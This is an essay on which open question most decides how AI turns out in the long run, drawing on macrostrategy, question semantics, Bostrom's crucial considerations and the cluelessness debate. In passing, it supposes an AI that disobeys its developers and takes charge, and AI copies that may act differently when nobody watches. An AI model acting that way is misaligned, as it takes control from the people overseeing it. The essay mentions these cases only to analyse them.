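# Which Open Questions Decide How AI Turns Out in the Long Run, and How to Tell

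## The idea that one open question decides how AI turns out

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that humanity's long-run prospects depend above all on one open question. Long-run here means centuries or more, well past the arrival of advanced AI. They think the world will go far better or far worse depending on how people answer the question, or whether they answer it in time, but they disagree about which question it is.

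In *The Most Important Question in AI Alignment*, Gonzalez (2019) asked which moral system superintelligent machines should use. Gonzalez reasoned that nothing has value in a universe without conscious creatures, so the most important question must be one whose answer would prevent extinction. Nuclear war, biological war and climate change also raise such questions, but Gonzalez chose AI without estimating how likely any of the four threats was.

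In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai (2023), a computer engineer with a long record in cryptography, started from science and worked back through probability theory and decision theory to the question of how to do philosophy at all, and whether AIs will be good at it. Dai holds that "all roads lead to metaphilosophy", but does not quite call it the most important question. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) asked whether AIs should be aligned to the user, the company that built the model, the law, or the AI's own sense of morality. He called this "maybe the most important question about what happens with powerful AI systems".

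In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the common view that everything depends on whether people can get AI systems to pursue the right goals. On that view, humanity loses control for good if people fail, and AI solves the remaining problems if they succeed. MacAskill and Moorhouse list other challenges, including the risk that whoever controls the AI seizes power, and the rights of digital beings. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill also called the character of AI models one of the most important and most neglected factors in how things go. That claim is much easier to defend than calling character the most important factor, because it allows that other factors may matter as much or more.

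Gonzalez, Dai and Patel cannot all be right about which question comes first. Choosing a moral system for a machine requires some way to tell good ethical arguments from bad ones, which is Dai's concern. Even if philosophers agreed on a method, someone would need the authority to apply it and write the result into the machine, which raises Patel's question. But any reason for trusting voters over a company, or a company over the AI's own conscience, depends on a view about what is worth protecting, and that leads back to Gonzalez. Each of them can argue that the other two need their answer first, so that argument is circular and cannot settle the dispute.

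Some of the disagreement may also be verbal. Gonzalez measures a question's importance by the disaster that answering it would prevent. Dai describes where a person ends up after repeatedly asking what a subject depends on. Patel worries about who will command a workforce of AIs, and part of his complaint is neglect, since society barely discusses the issue. A question could rank high on any one of these measures and low on the others.

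### Background

*Superintelligence* means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligent system would outdo the best virologist and the best trial lawyer at their own work, and its owner could run thousands of copies at once.

An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse made a rough estimate, based on trends up to early 2025, that the amount of AI research labour could grow 25-fold a year. The hardware available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. Human research labour grows by about 4% a year. This difference has little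 effect on total research effort while AI does little of the research. But if AI and human researchers each contributed one unit of effort, the total a year later would be about 26 units, up from 2. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect growth on that scale to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

To give a feel for the pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. In that decade, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. This pace is a problem because people do not think, argue or hold elections ten times faster when their technology improves ten times faster. If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse also illustrate the mismatch by imagining a century of ordinary length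 in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat under 50%. The biggest influence on Lifland and colleagues' forecast was a report from METR, which measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. These estimates are uncertain (METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate), but they suggest that AI is already speeding up AI development.

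*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. In the standard example of failure, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (whom Gonzalez cites), someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth, and then as much of the universe as it can reach, into paperclips. The machine is working properly and pursuing its goal very competently. Greater intelligence would not correct the goal because, according to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

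Gonzalez uses "value alignment" more broadly, to mean matching a machine's values to those of humanity. Under the narrower definition, an army of robots that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders is an alignment success, and Patel says much the same about obedient AI workers in general. Someone who says that alignment decides everything may therefore mean an engineering task, or that task together with all of ethics and politics.

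*Lock-in* is a situation, such as a set of values or a distribution of power, that becomes very hard to reverse. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can mutiny, and successors, who can change course. Both dangers would be much smaller for a ruler whose soldiers and police were all obedient AIs. Lock-in could also be good. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could agree to share power before superintelligence arrives, and such an agreement would be more valuable if it were hard to undo.

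The *expected value* of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighting each by its probability. For results worth v₁, v₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two projects. The first has a 1% chance of averting a loss of 10,000 units and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is 100. The second is certain to gain 50. The first is the better choice, but if its chance of success is really 0.1%, its expected value is only 10 and the second is much better. Claims about the most important question often depend on multiplying an enormous value by a probability that nobody knows well. Gonzalez writes that people must take any non-negligible probability of an existential threat seriously. This is an expected-value argument without numbers, so it gives no basis for ranking AI above nuclear war.

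Which question seems most important also depends on which outcomes a writer considers. Gonzalez focuses on extinction. According to Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*, MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* is about how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. The question of how to share out the resources of space could seem trivial to someone who thinks only about extinction, but very important to someone who thinks about the centuries after it has been avoided.

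### Macrostrategy

A small research field called macrostrategy studies comparisons of this kind. EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* defines it as the study of how present-day actions may influence humanity's long-term future. Bostrom pioneered the field, and it was a core interest of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre he directed until it closed in 2024.

Macrostrategists assess very general hypotheses, such as the "hinge of history" hypothesis that people alive now have unusual influence over the future, and the "vulnerable world" hypothesis that some future technology would devastate civilisation by default. Macrostrategists also develop concepts such as existential risk and the crucial consideration, Bostrom's term for an idea or fact that would overturn a plan. They study future technologies too, more abstractly than someone deciding which charity to fund would normally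 want.

The most active group on the AI side is probably Forethought, a research organisation founded by Max Dalton, Will MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar to work out how to get through the transition to superintelligent AI. Its stated aim is to tackle "the most important questions we can find", which presupposes some way of telling which questions those are. It has taken up at least one of the candidates directly in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a discussion with Dai as the guest that starts from whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

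These writers belong to a small circle. Moorhouse worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before he joined Forethought, according to Harvard's *Fin Moorhouse*, and much of the debate takes place on the same few websites. Agreement among several of them that a question matters is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never read each other.

### Question, answer, problem and decision

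People who call a question decisive often conflate four things: the question, its answer, the problem it belongs to, and the decision it bears on. In the forecasts of late 2026, for example, the question is when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers, and Lifland and colleagues answer 2027. The problem is that, in their judgement, AI companies are not on track to align such a system. The decision is whether to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, and they favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

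Mowshowitz answers the question differently but reaches nearly the same decision. He thinks superhuman AI researchers probably won't arrive in 2027, but he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it that year, and he concludes that the world needs more time. He also asks for plans that would still work if these systems arrive later. A more exact date would therefore help very little in choosing between his position and that of Lifland and colleagues. It could matter a great deal to someone who expects no such systems before 2050 and sees no reason to slow down.

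The value of having an answer also differs from the value of working on the question. Gonzalez looks for a question "whose immediate answer would prevent the ultimate moral disaster", but people can only choose whether to spend years working on it, perhaps without result. Gonzalez goes on to argue that attempts to define "should" in "which moral system should machines use" are circular or never end. If that is right, the work could be wasted even if the answer would be very valuable. People may also accept a false answer and act on it. For example, a government that wrongly concludes that no AI system can suffer will base its laws on that mistake.

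People often confuse a question with a problem, especially when they discuss alignment. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares the hope of solving alignment to expecting a single paper called "The Solution to Geopolitical Stability". Governments have to keep maintaining and renegotiating stability, and on this view alignment needs the same continuing work. The comparison may go too far, since parts of alignment look like ordinary engineering. An engineer can make a model follow instructions more reliably without knowing whose instructions it should follow. Still, a problem can contain dozens of questions, and answering one of them may not solve the problem.

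Work on a problem that raises philosophical questions also doesn't have to wait for philosophers to answer them. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) accepts some versions of the common idea that alignment is partly a philosophical problem and rejects others. He rejects the version on which people need to build AIs that they would trust as dictators of the universe, which would make a great deal of moral philosophy a precondition for safe AI. But he thinks AIs will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, so in his view it matters how AIs reason about philosophy even if nobody gives them a finished theory.

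A question has a deadline only when a decision that depends on it does. A commenter under Dai's post granted that metaphilosophy was important but ranked it below government regulation and practical AI safety, expecting that humanity would die out before it could use better philosophy unless those came first. Dai replied that extinction is not the worst possible outcome, and that surviving into a dystopia run by a narrowly aligned superintelligence might be more frightening. They could agree on how fundamental the question is and still disagree about what to work on this year. One can compare such claims by judging each proposed question on the same six criteria: priority, stakes, decision relevance, persistence, urgency and answerability.

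## What it could mean to call a question foundational

Someone who calls a question foundational may have priority, stakes or decision relevance in mind. Stakes come in two forms, so the word has four senses:

- *Priority*: the answer fixes the answers to other questions.
- *Truth stakes*: the long-run outcome depends on which answer is true.
- *Belief stakes*: the long-run outcome depends on which answer people accept and act on, whether or not it is true.
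- *Decision relevance*: knowing the answer would change which choice is best.

An example helps distinguish them. A town has one well, and the question is whether the water contains arsenic. The council closes the well if it believes there is arsenic and leaves it open otherwise. The table gives the result for the town in arbitrary units.

| | Council closes the well | Council leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
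| Arsenic | −10 | −100 |
| No arsenic | −10 | 0 |

The truth stakes are the difference between the two rows within one column. Arsenic makes a difference of 100 if the well is open and none if it is closed, because then nobody drinks the water. The belief stakes are the difference between the two columns within one row. If there is arsenic, the council's believing so improves the outcome by 90. If there is none, closing the well by mistake makes the outcome worse by 10. The question has decision relevance because the best choice differs between the rows.

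If the town has a second well that is just as good, it loses nothing by closing the first, so both entries of −10 become 0. Arsenic in an open well would still do 100 units of harm, and so would a council that kept the well open because it wrongly believed the water was clean. Both kinds of stakes are therefore still high. But closing the well is now at least as good as leaving it open in both rows, so the council can close it without testing, and the answer is useless for the decision. Priority is different from both stakes and usefulness. If the school draws its water from the well, the answer also settles whether the school's water contains arsenic, even if nobody ever drinks it.

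A question can have belief stakes even if it has no true answer. People have fought wars over who was the rightful heir to a throne, and in some of those disputes there may have been no fact beyond what enough people accepted. Gonzalez's question about which moral system machines should use may also have no uniquely correct answer, but the system people choose will still shape the future.

### Priority as entailment between questions

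An exact version of priority comes from work on the meaning of questions in ordinary language. In *Partitioning Logical Space*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1990) define entailment between questions using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Question Q entails question R if, in every possible world, any statement that gives a true answer to Q also gives a true answer to R. "Who walks in the garden?" entails "Does Mary walk in the garden?", because a full list of the walkers shows whether Mary is one of them.

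On their theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* sets out, a question has exactly one true and complete answer in each world. The complete answers exclude one another and together cover every world. A question therefore divides the worlds into cells, one for each complete answer. van Rooij, in *Comparing Questions and Answers*, puts entailment in terms of these cells. Q entails R when every cell of Q lies inside a cell of R:

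Q ⊨ R if and only if, for every q in Q, there is some r in R with q ⊆ r

Four possible worlds are enough to illustrate this. Suppose nobody knows whether a superintelligent AI will obey its developers, or whether the developers would share power if it did. Suppose also that a disobedient AI would take charge itself.

| | Developers would share power | Developers would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys | w1 | w2 |
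| AI disobeys | w3 | w4 |

Three questions divide these worlds differently:

```
Does the AI        Would the developers     Who ends up
obey?              share power?             in charge?

+---------+        +----+----+              +----+----+
| w1   w2 |        | w1 | w2 |              | w1 | w2 |
+---------+        |    |    |              +----+----+
| w3   w4 |        | w3 | w4 |              | w3   w4 |
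+---------+        +----+----+              +---------+
```

"Who ends up in charge?" has three cells: the public (w1), the developers (w2) and the AI (w3 and w4). Each of them lies inside a cell of "Does the AI obey?", so anyone who learns who ends up in charge also learns whether the AI obeyed. But learning that the AI obeyed doesn't settle who ends up in charge, because the cell for "yes, it obeys" contains both w1 and w2. The questions about obedience and about sharing power do not entail each other.

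In these four worlds, though, only learning that the AI disobeys would settle who ends up in charge. If it obeys, the developers might still keep power for themselves, which is one of the dangers that MacAskill and Moorhouse list. People who think everything depends on alignment, by contrast, treat either answer as settling what follows.

Strict entailment rules out such one-sided cases, and van Rooij uses two patients to show why. If John and Mary are both sick, the answer to "Are John and Mary both sick?" also tells you that John is sick. But if Mary were well, the answer would be "no", and you still wouldn't know whether John was sick. People choosing a question to work on don't yet know which answer they will get, so they can count on it to settle another question only if every possible answer would. A looser version of priority is still useful, because an answer can narrow down another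 question by ruling out some of its possible answers.

Whether one question entails another can also depend on what people already take for granted. Shan and ten Cate give the example of a party in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*. If everyone knows that all the invited people are going, and nobody else is, then "Who got invited?" and "Who is going?" entail each other. In the four worlds, someone who is sure that the developers would never share power can cross out w1 and w3. In the remaining worlds, w2 and w4, the answer to "Does the AI obey?" settles who is in charge. Two people can therefore disagree about which question comes first only because they have crossed out different worlds. *Questions and dependency in intuitionistic logic* (2017) describes these as cases where, given certain statements, some questions completely determine another.

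Claims of priority in the AI debate rarely meet this standard. Dai argues that people need a way of doing philosophy well before they can trust any answer in ethics. But a complete account of how to do philosophy well would not entail the right moral system, just as the rules for running a fair trial do not entail the verdict. The method would help people find and trust an answer, which may be very valuable. But this is a claim about how people can make progress, and the history of inquiry bears on it more than logic does.

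When one question entails another, the answer to the first also may not explain the answer to the second, even though it lets us work it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 40-foot pole with a taut 50-foot wire running from its top to a point on the ground 30 feet from its base. Anyone who knows the length and position of the wire can work out the height of the pole, but the pole isn't 40 feet high because of the wire. Likewise, "Who ends up in charge?" entails "Does the AI obey?", although whether the AI obeys helps determine who ends up in charge. Someone who calls a question foundational because it concerns a deep cause therefore needs an argument beyond entailment.

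Some questions don't fit neatly into cells. One of the encyclopedia's examples is "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The reply that Ann isn't coming removes the issue without resolving it in the way the speaker wanted, and the basic theory can't distinguish this reply from one that does. Many questions about AI have this conditional form, such as what people would owe an AI if it could suffer. Others have a presupposition, a statement that must be true for the question to have any true answer. "Which moral system should machines use?" presupposes that there is one they should use. A philosopher who concludes that there is none has corrected the question but, on most theories, has not directly answered it.

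Inquisitive semantics, a newer approach, lets complete answers overlap and counts any statement that resolves the issue as an answer. It still gives dependency between questions the same logical form. *Inquisitive first-order logic is neither compact nor recursively axiomatizable* (2026) treats this dependency as a kind of entailment.

### Three hard cases

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls it "a foundational unsolved problem in mathematics", where "foundational" clearly refers to priority. Before it was proved, Quanta Magazine called it arguably the most important open question in mathematics because so much else would follow from it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), mathematicians had written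 reams of proofs that assumed the hypothesis.

Even in this case, disproving the hypothesis would not show that the results that assume it are false. They would lose their proofs, and mathematicians would have to start again on each of them. A partial answer could also be enough for many purposes. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told Quanta Magazine that limiting the number of possible exceptions to the hypothesis can often be as good as having the hypothesis itself.

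Its stakes look small by comparison. Kenneth Ribet, a mathematician at Berkeley, says in Popular Science's *A British mathematician thinks he’s cracked a secret worth a million bucks* that the hypothesis "by itself does not have spectacular consequences". AI helped to prove it in November 2026, but Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians had widely assumed it for decades. The proof therefore hardly changed the accepted answer, and anyone whose plans depended on the hypothesis could have acted on it long before.

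How someone pursues a question can matter much more than the answer. *Understanding AI* describes Bostrom's scenario in which an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, which would be a catastrophe whether the hypothesis was true or false.

The Riemann case also exposes a weakness in the formal definition. A mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" has only one cell, and every question entails it, even "Is it raining?". Shan and ten Cate discuss the same difficulty with sums. If questions are divisions of possible worlds, asking what 16 plus 2 makes is the same as asking what 3 times 6 makes. To give the hypothesis any priority, the "worlds" must include situations that mathematicians cannot yet rule out, even if those situations are impossible. The definition needs the same change for ethics,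 since many philosophers think that the basic moral truths also could not have been otherwise.

The question of whether physical limits rule out travel to other stars is almost the opposite case. The truth stakes are enormous, because the answer determines whether humanity's descendants are confined to a single solar system or can reach perhaps billions. But people can't change those limits through their beliefs or votes.

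A question can matter to a decision even if nobody can change the answer, just as a weather forecast helps people decide whether to take an umbrella. It matters when different answers favour different choices, so the same question can matter to some decisions and not others. Suppose the long-run future is worth 1,000 units if humanity must stay in the solar system and 1,000,000 if it can leave. Project A would raise that value by 1%, and project C would raise it by 2%. C is better than A in either case, so someone choosing between those two can ignore the question of whether humanity can leave. Project B would bring 50 units to people alive today and do nothing for the future. A would add 10 units if humanity must stay and 10,000 if it can leave, so the choice between A and B depends entirely on the answer.

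The consequences of using a particular AI can depend both on whether it can suffer and on whether people believe it can. Suppose a company runs ten thousand copies of it around the clock, and everyone assumes that it feels nothing. If they are right, little is wrong, but if they are mistaken, the company is causing suffering on a large scale and nobody is trying to stop it. People will protect an AI that can suffer only if they accept that it can. If they wrongly believe that an AI can suffer, they may spend money on protecting it, or hesitate to shut it down when it becomes dangerous.

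Decision relevance depends on how burdensome caution would be, as it did with the second well. If preventing any possible suffering required no sacrifice, the company should do it without waiting for an answer. The question has rather little priority, since an answer for one AI may not apply to the next model. "What makes any system able to suffer?" would have much more priority, because its answer, together with the facts about how each system works, would settle whether each one can suffer. That is a reason to prefer the broader question, but taken further, the same reasoning favors a question too broad to be useful.

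### The question that always wins

"What should we do?" entails every other practical question, because a complete answer would give the best choice in every decision people face, including who should control AI and how to treat it. By the standard of priority, it ranks above all of them, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide where to begin.

The factual counterpart is the "Big Question" in Roberts's *Information structure in discourse* (2012), "What is the way things are?" Answering it would answer every other question. Roberts, a linguist, is describing how conversations work, and she points out that people make progress by choosing subquestions that are easier to handle. Their practical goals largely determine which ones they take up first. If they answer enough subquestions, they have answered the larger question too, so working on the parts of a master question is a way of working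 on the whole.

Some serious candidates for foundational questions are almost as broad as "What should we do?", which nobody proposes as a research project. For example, "Which moral system should superintelligent machines use?" covers what machines should do in every situation that a superintelligence might face, and part of its apparent importance comes from that breadth.

Merging two questions, which means asking for both answers at once, causes the same trouble on a smaller scale. As Groenendijk and Stokhof note, a conjunction of questions entails each of its parts. In the four worlds, merging "Does the AI obey?" with "Would the developers share power?" gives a question with four cells of one world each, which entails all three of the questions in the drawing. So anyone who has found the most important question can improve on it by adding another, even "Will it rain in Oxford tomorrow?",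 because answering the merged question settles everything that answering the original would, and more.

Splitting a question can make it look less important. "Who should control AI?" looks like one of the great questions of the century, but if it were split into fifty questions about particular agencies, companies and courts, perhaps none of them would make a top ten, even though nothing about the world had changed. There is no agreed way to divide questions, so ranking them by importance is like ranking countries by size when anyone can redraw the borders.

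We also can't always divide the value of answering a merged question among its parts. If a safe opens only with two keys, knowing where one key is gets you nothing without the other. Knowing where both are is worth whatever is in the safe, and there is no single correct way to split that value between the two answers.

*Questioning to resolve decision problems* (van Rooy 2003), an earlier paper by van Rooij under another spelling of his name, sharpens the problem with a 1953 theorem of David Blackwell's. The theorem is about the value of information, the expected gain from learning an answer before choosing. If getting answers takes no resources, Q entails R exactly when Q is worth at least as much as R in every possible decision. If neither question entails the other, Q is worth more in some decisions and R in others. For example, an engineer deciding whether to leave an AI running overnight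 would mainly want to know whether it obeys, while a legislator deciding whether to put its developers under outside control might find it more useful to know whether those developers would share power.

Someone might claim that a single question is the most important one for every possible decision. By the theorem, this is true only if the question entails all its rivals, which makes it a master question. For any other question, some decision makes a rival worth more. Defenders can reasonably reply that they mean only the decisions humanity actually faces, but then they need to name those decisions. People who disagree about which question is most important may be thinking of different decisions.

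### What a fair comparison needs

The questions should be of similar breadth. Van Rooij measures breadth in bits, using the entropy of information theory:

E(Q) = Σ P(q) × log₂(1/P(q))

P(q) is the probability of each complete answer. A yes/no question with equally likely answers has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a question with eight equally likely answers has 3. If one of two answers has a probability of three quarters, the question has only about 0.81 bits, because that answer is already more likely.

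Patel's question, whether AIs should be aligned to the user, the company, the law or their own sense of morality, has four answers, so it has at most 2 bits. Gonzalez's question would have about 10 bits if there were 1,000 equally plausible moral systems. A yes/no question about one AI model has at most 1 bit, so ranking Gonzalez's question above it is a lopsided comparison. Bits measure a question's size, not its importance, since a fair coin toss also has 1 bit. They also depend on probabilities that people may dispute.

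Van Rooy partly solves the padding problem by preferring the less detailed of two questions that are equally useful for a decision. This rules out the question with Oxford's weather added, as long as the weather is irrelevant to the decision. It doesn't help when the addition is even slightly useful, because the merged question is then more useful than the original.

People should also be able to recognise an answer when they have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that there is no single everyday notion of an answer, and that what satisfies one person may be no use to another. Van Rooy repeats an example from the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg. Jill is about to step off a plane when the flight attendant asks whether she knows where she is. She says "Helsinki", which satisfies the flight attendant. If she gives a taxi driver the same answer as she gets out of his cab, he will conclude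 that she is lost. "Machines should promote well-being" might likewise satisfy a reader of philosophy while telling an engineer almost nothing about what to build.

A question can also be easier to answer when the answer only has to guide a decision. Someone who wants an Italian newspaper needs to know only one place that sells one, and van Rooy points out that they don't need a complete list of such places. People deciding how to train next year's AI may similarly need only one acceptable set of values, or a way to avoid the worst ones, rather than a complete theory of what is valuable.

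So a fair comparison also needs a stated decision, including who is choosing, between which options and by when. Suppose a company must decide tonight whether to leave ten thousand copies of an AI running without supervision. The yes/no questions "Does this AI follow instructions when nobody is watching?" and "Can this AI suffer?" both bear on that choice. Engineers know roughly what evidence would answer the first question, but there is no agreed test for suffering. If the copies can reach the company's bank accounts, the first question probably matters more tonight. The second could well matter more if the copies are sealed off from everything outside and the work might be miserable for anything that could feel it.

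## Questions whose answers overturn a plan

Some answers only adjust a plan, while others overturn it. The company might add a few checks if it learns that its unsupervised copies make more mistakes at night, but it may have to give up the whole idea if it learns that the copies are suffering. The second discovery would be a crucial consideration, a concept Bostrom set out in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), a talk to effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with the resources they have.

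His example is a hiker with a map and a compass who is deciding how much water to pour out to lighten the pack while keeping enough to reach the destination. Then the hiker notices that the compass's magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and the careful reasoning about the exact bearing is worthless.

Bostrom defines a "crucial consideration" in two ways. Informally, it is a consideration that would overturn the conclusions people would otherwise reach about where to direct their efforts. The stricter definition holds the standard of value fixed, for instance as the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. People pursue that standard through a high-level subgoal, such as preventing extinction, and a crucial consideration radically changes the expected value of pursuing that subgoal. Bostrom uses the informal definition when the standard itself is in doubt.

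The informal definition is closer to decision relevance and the strict one to stakes, so the same news can meet one definition and not the other. Suppose a foundation values its work on pandemics at 100 units and its work on asteroids at 99. News that lowers the pandemic figure to 98 changes the plan, but missing it would lose the foundation only one unit. News that raises the pandemic figure to 1,000 is radical but leaves the plan unchanged.

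A crucial consideration is also an answer, not a question. If the hiker asks "Is the magnet loose?", only a yes overturns the plan. But the hiker never thought to ask. This is a problem for anyone ranking questions by importance, because they can rank only questions that someone has thought of.

Some ideas matter only in combination, so we can't simply judge the value of each one alone. Bostrom calls an idea a crucial consideration component if it isn't a crucial consideration by itself but has a good chance of playing a central part in one. Insects, which he also discusses, may be an example. Their enormous numbers mean little for ethics if they feel nothing, and learning that a single insect can feel might change few plans. Together, the two facts could mean that a policy's effects on insects outweigh its effects on people, at least for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being.

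### Deliberation ladders

A deliberation ladder is a series of crucial considerations about the same subgoal that point in opposite directions. Bostrom's main example is whether to increase funding for nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build things with atomic precision. He takes parts of the example from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

| Step | New consideration | More funding? |
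|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Yes |
| 2 | It could also produce weapons that threaten humanity's survival. | No |
| 3 | Someone will almost certainly develop it anyway. If responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will get there first. | Yes |
| 4 | The responsible people are already ahead. More money would only bring the danger sooner, with less time to prepare. | No |
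| 5 | Nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way. The earlier it starts, the longer it will take, which gives more time to prepare. | Yes, as much as possible |
| 6 | Superintelligence or ubiquitous surveillance could remove the danger if it came first. | No, and oppose it |
| 7 | Opposition would antagonise scientists whose cooperation is worth more than any likely effect on national funding. | Don't oppose it |

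The recommendation reverses at every step from 2 to 6, and step 7 withdraws the opposition without going back to asking for money.

Steps 4 and 5 are consistent because they measure different intervals. Suppose a project launched today would take 30 years, while one launched in 20 years would take only 15 because it could build on better technology. Waiting would delay completion by five years, from year 30 to year 35. But if serious preparation starts only when the project does, waiting would cut the time to prepare from 30 years to 15.

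Step 6 depends on which danger arrives first. Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each have a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, and a superintelligence that arrives safely removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, civilisation has to survive both, and the risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. This assumes that both technologies will arrive eventually. In his slides, Bostrom calls the general version of this assumption the technological completion conjecture: unless research effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

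Step 7 applies to a small group with little influence over budgets. A government that could set the budget would have much less reason to accept it, so even the last step's conclusion depends on who is choosing. There is also no reason to think the steps end there. Bostrom's other example, about whether to vote in a national election, changes direction at each of ten steps, and he says it stopped only because "we ran out of steam".

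Ladders like these seem rarer in ordinary life, and Bostrom offers several possible reasons. Billions of people have tried to raise a family or have a good career, and they got feedback when they failed. Evolution may also have shaped human preferences to suit opportunities that people can exploit. A utilitarian, by contrast, cares mostly about things nobody has experienced, such as what advanced civilisations do billions of years from now.

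The goal itself can also be hard to understand. The universe might be infinite, and it is unclear how to compare infinite amounts of value or how anyone could change the total. Humanity may also be near enough to a turning point such as superintelligence to see some of what will shape the future, but too far away to know what to do about it. These problems matter less to most people's private goals, since few would value raising a thousand children a thousand times as much as raising one.

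Bostrom's last reason is that researchers only recently found some of the concepts they use to explore these issues, and are still making discoveries with them. If that is the main reason, discoveries should eventually become rarer. But if the main reason is lack of feedback, discoveries could stop because people have run out of ideas while still being wrong, which would be much worse.

### Why an overturning question need not be final

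Which question ends up deciding the plan depends partly on when people stop thinking. The answer to "Is nanotechnology dangerous?" reverses the plan at step 2. The plan reverses again at step 3, although that answer hasn't changed and the next few steps still depend on it. Someone who stopped at step 2 could have called the nanotechnology question decisive, and someone who stopped at step 5 could have said the same about how people prepare for disasters.

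Gonzalez's claim about the most important question could also be overturned, because it relies on the importance of preventing extinction. Bostrom notes that if some possible futures are like hell, it might be right to accept slightly more risk of other catastrophes to make those futures less likely. That could change which question about AI matters most, and a further argument could change it back.

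A history of reversals is also a reason to trust each new verdict less. Suppose a plan looks worth V, but there is a probability r that some undiscovered consideration would show it to be as harmful as it now looks beneficial. Its expected value is then:

(1 − r)V − rV = (1 − 2r)V

If V is 100, the plan is worth 80 when r is 0.1, 20 when r is 0.4, and nothing when r is 0.5. Bostrom similarly advises, without the formula, that changes in expected value are probably smaller than they first appear. The formula requires an estimate of r, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can make one.

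### The argument that we are clueless

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman published an influential objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends entirely on its consequences. In outline, it goes like this:

1. An action's consequences include everything that results from it, for all time.
2. People can foresee only a small part of these consequences.
3. The unforeseen part is usually much larger in value than the foreseen part.
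4. So people have no idea which of two actions will have better consequences overall.
5. A moral theory has to be able to guide people, and consequentialism can't.

Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) defends the third premise with the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows from the decision to help.

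Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects will not roughly cancel out. If each effect independently adds or subtracts one unit, with equal probability, the total's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. After 10,000 effects, the total is on average about 80 units from zero, far more than a foreseen benefit of one unit.

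She nevertheless thinks that this version of the problem is harmless, because people can act on expected consequences instead of actual ones. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Let the world be worth v₁ without the dictator and v₂ with him, and let each story have probability p. Together they change the expected advantage of helping by:

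p(v₁ − v₂) + p(v₂ − v₁) = 0

The known benefit to the old lady is then all that remains.

This reply needs some version of the principle of indifference, that people should give equal probability to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects the principle, and an unrestricted version does lead to contradictions. If a book's colour is unknown, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that this rules out only the unrestricted version, and that doctors and coin-tossers both depend on some narrower one. Mason had gone further in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), arguing that nobody can defend the principle independently but that practical reasoning would collapse without it. Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists*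 (2014), used statistical theory to argue that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if no one can trace the effects of a single act.

Greaves is more worried by what she calls complex cluelessness. In these cases, people have some reasons to think that one action's indirect effects will be systematically better, other reasons to think they will be systematically worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is nets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the young lives the nets save. But saving those lives also affects population size for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so indifference doesn't help. The nanotechnology ladder has much the same structure. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction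 between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

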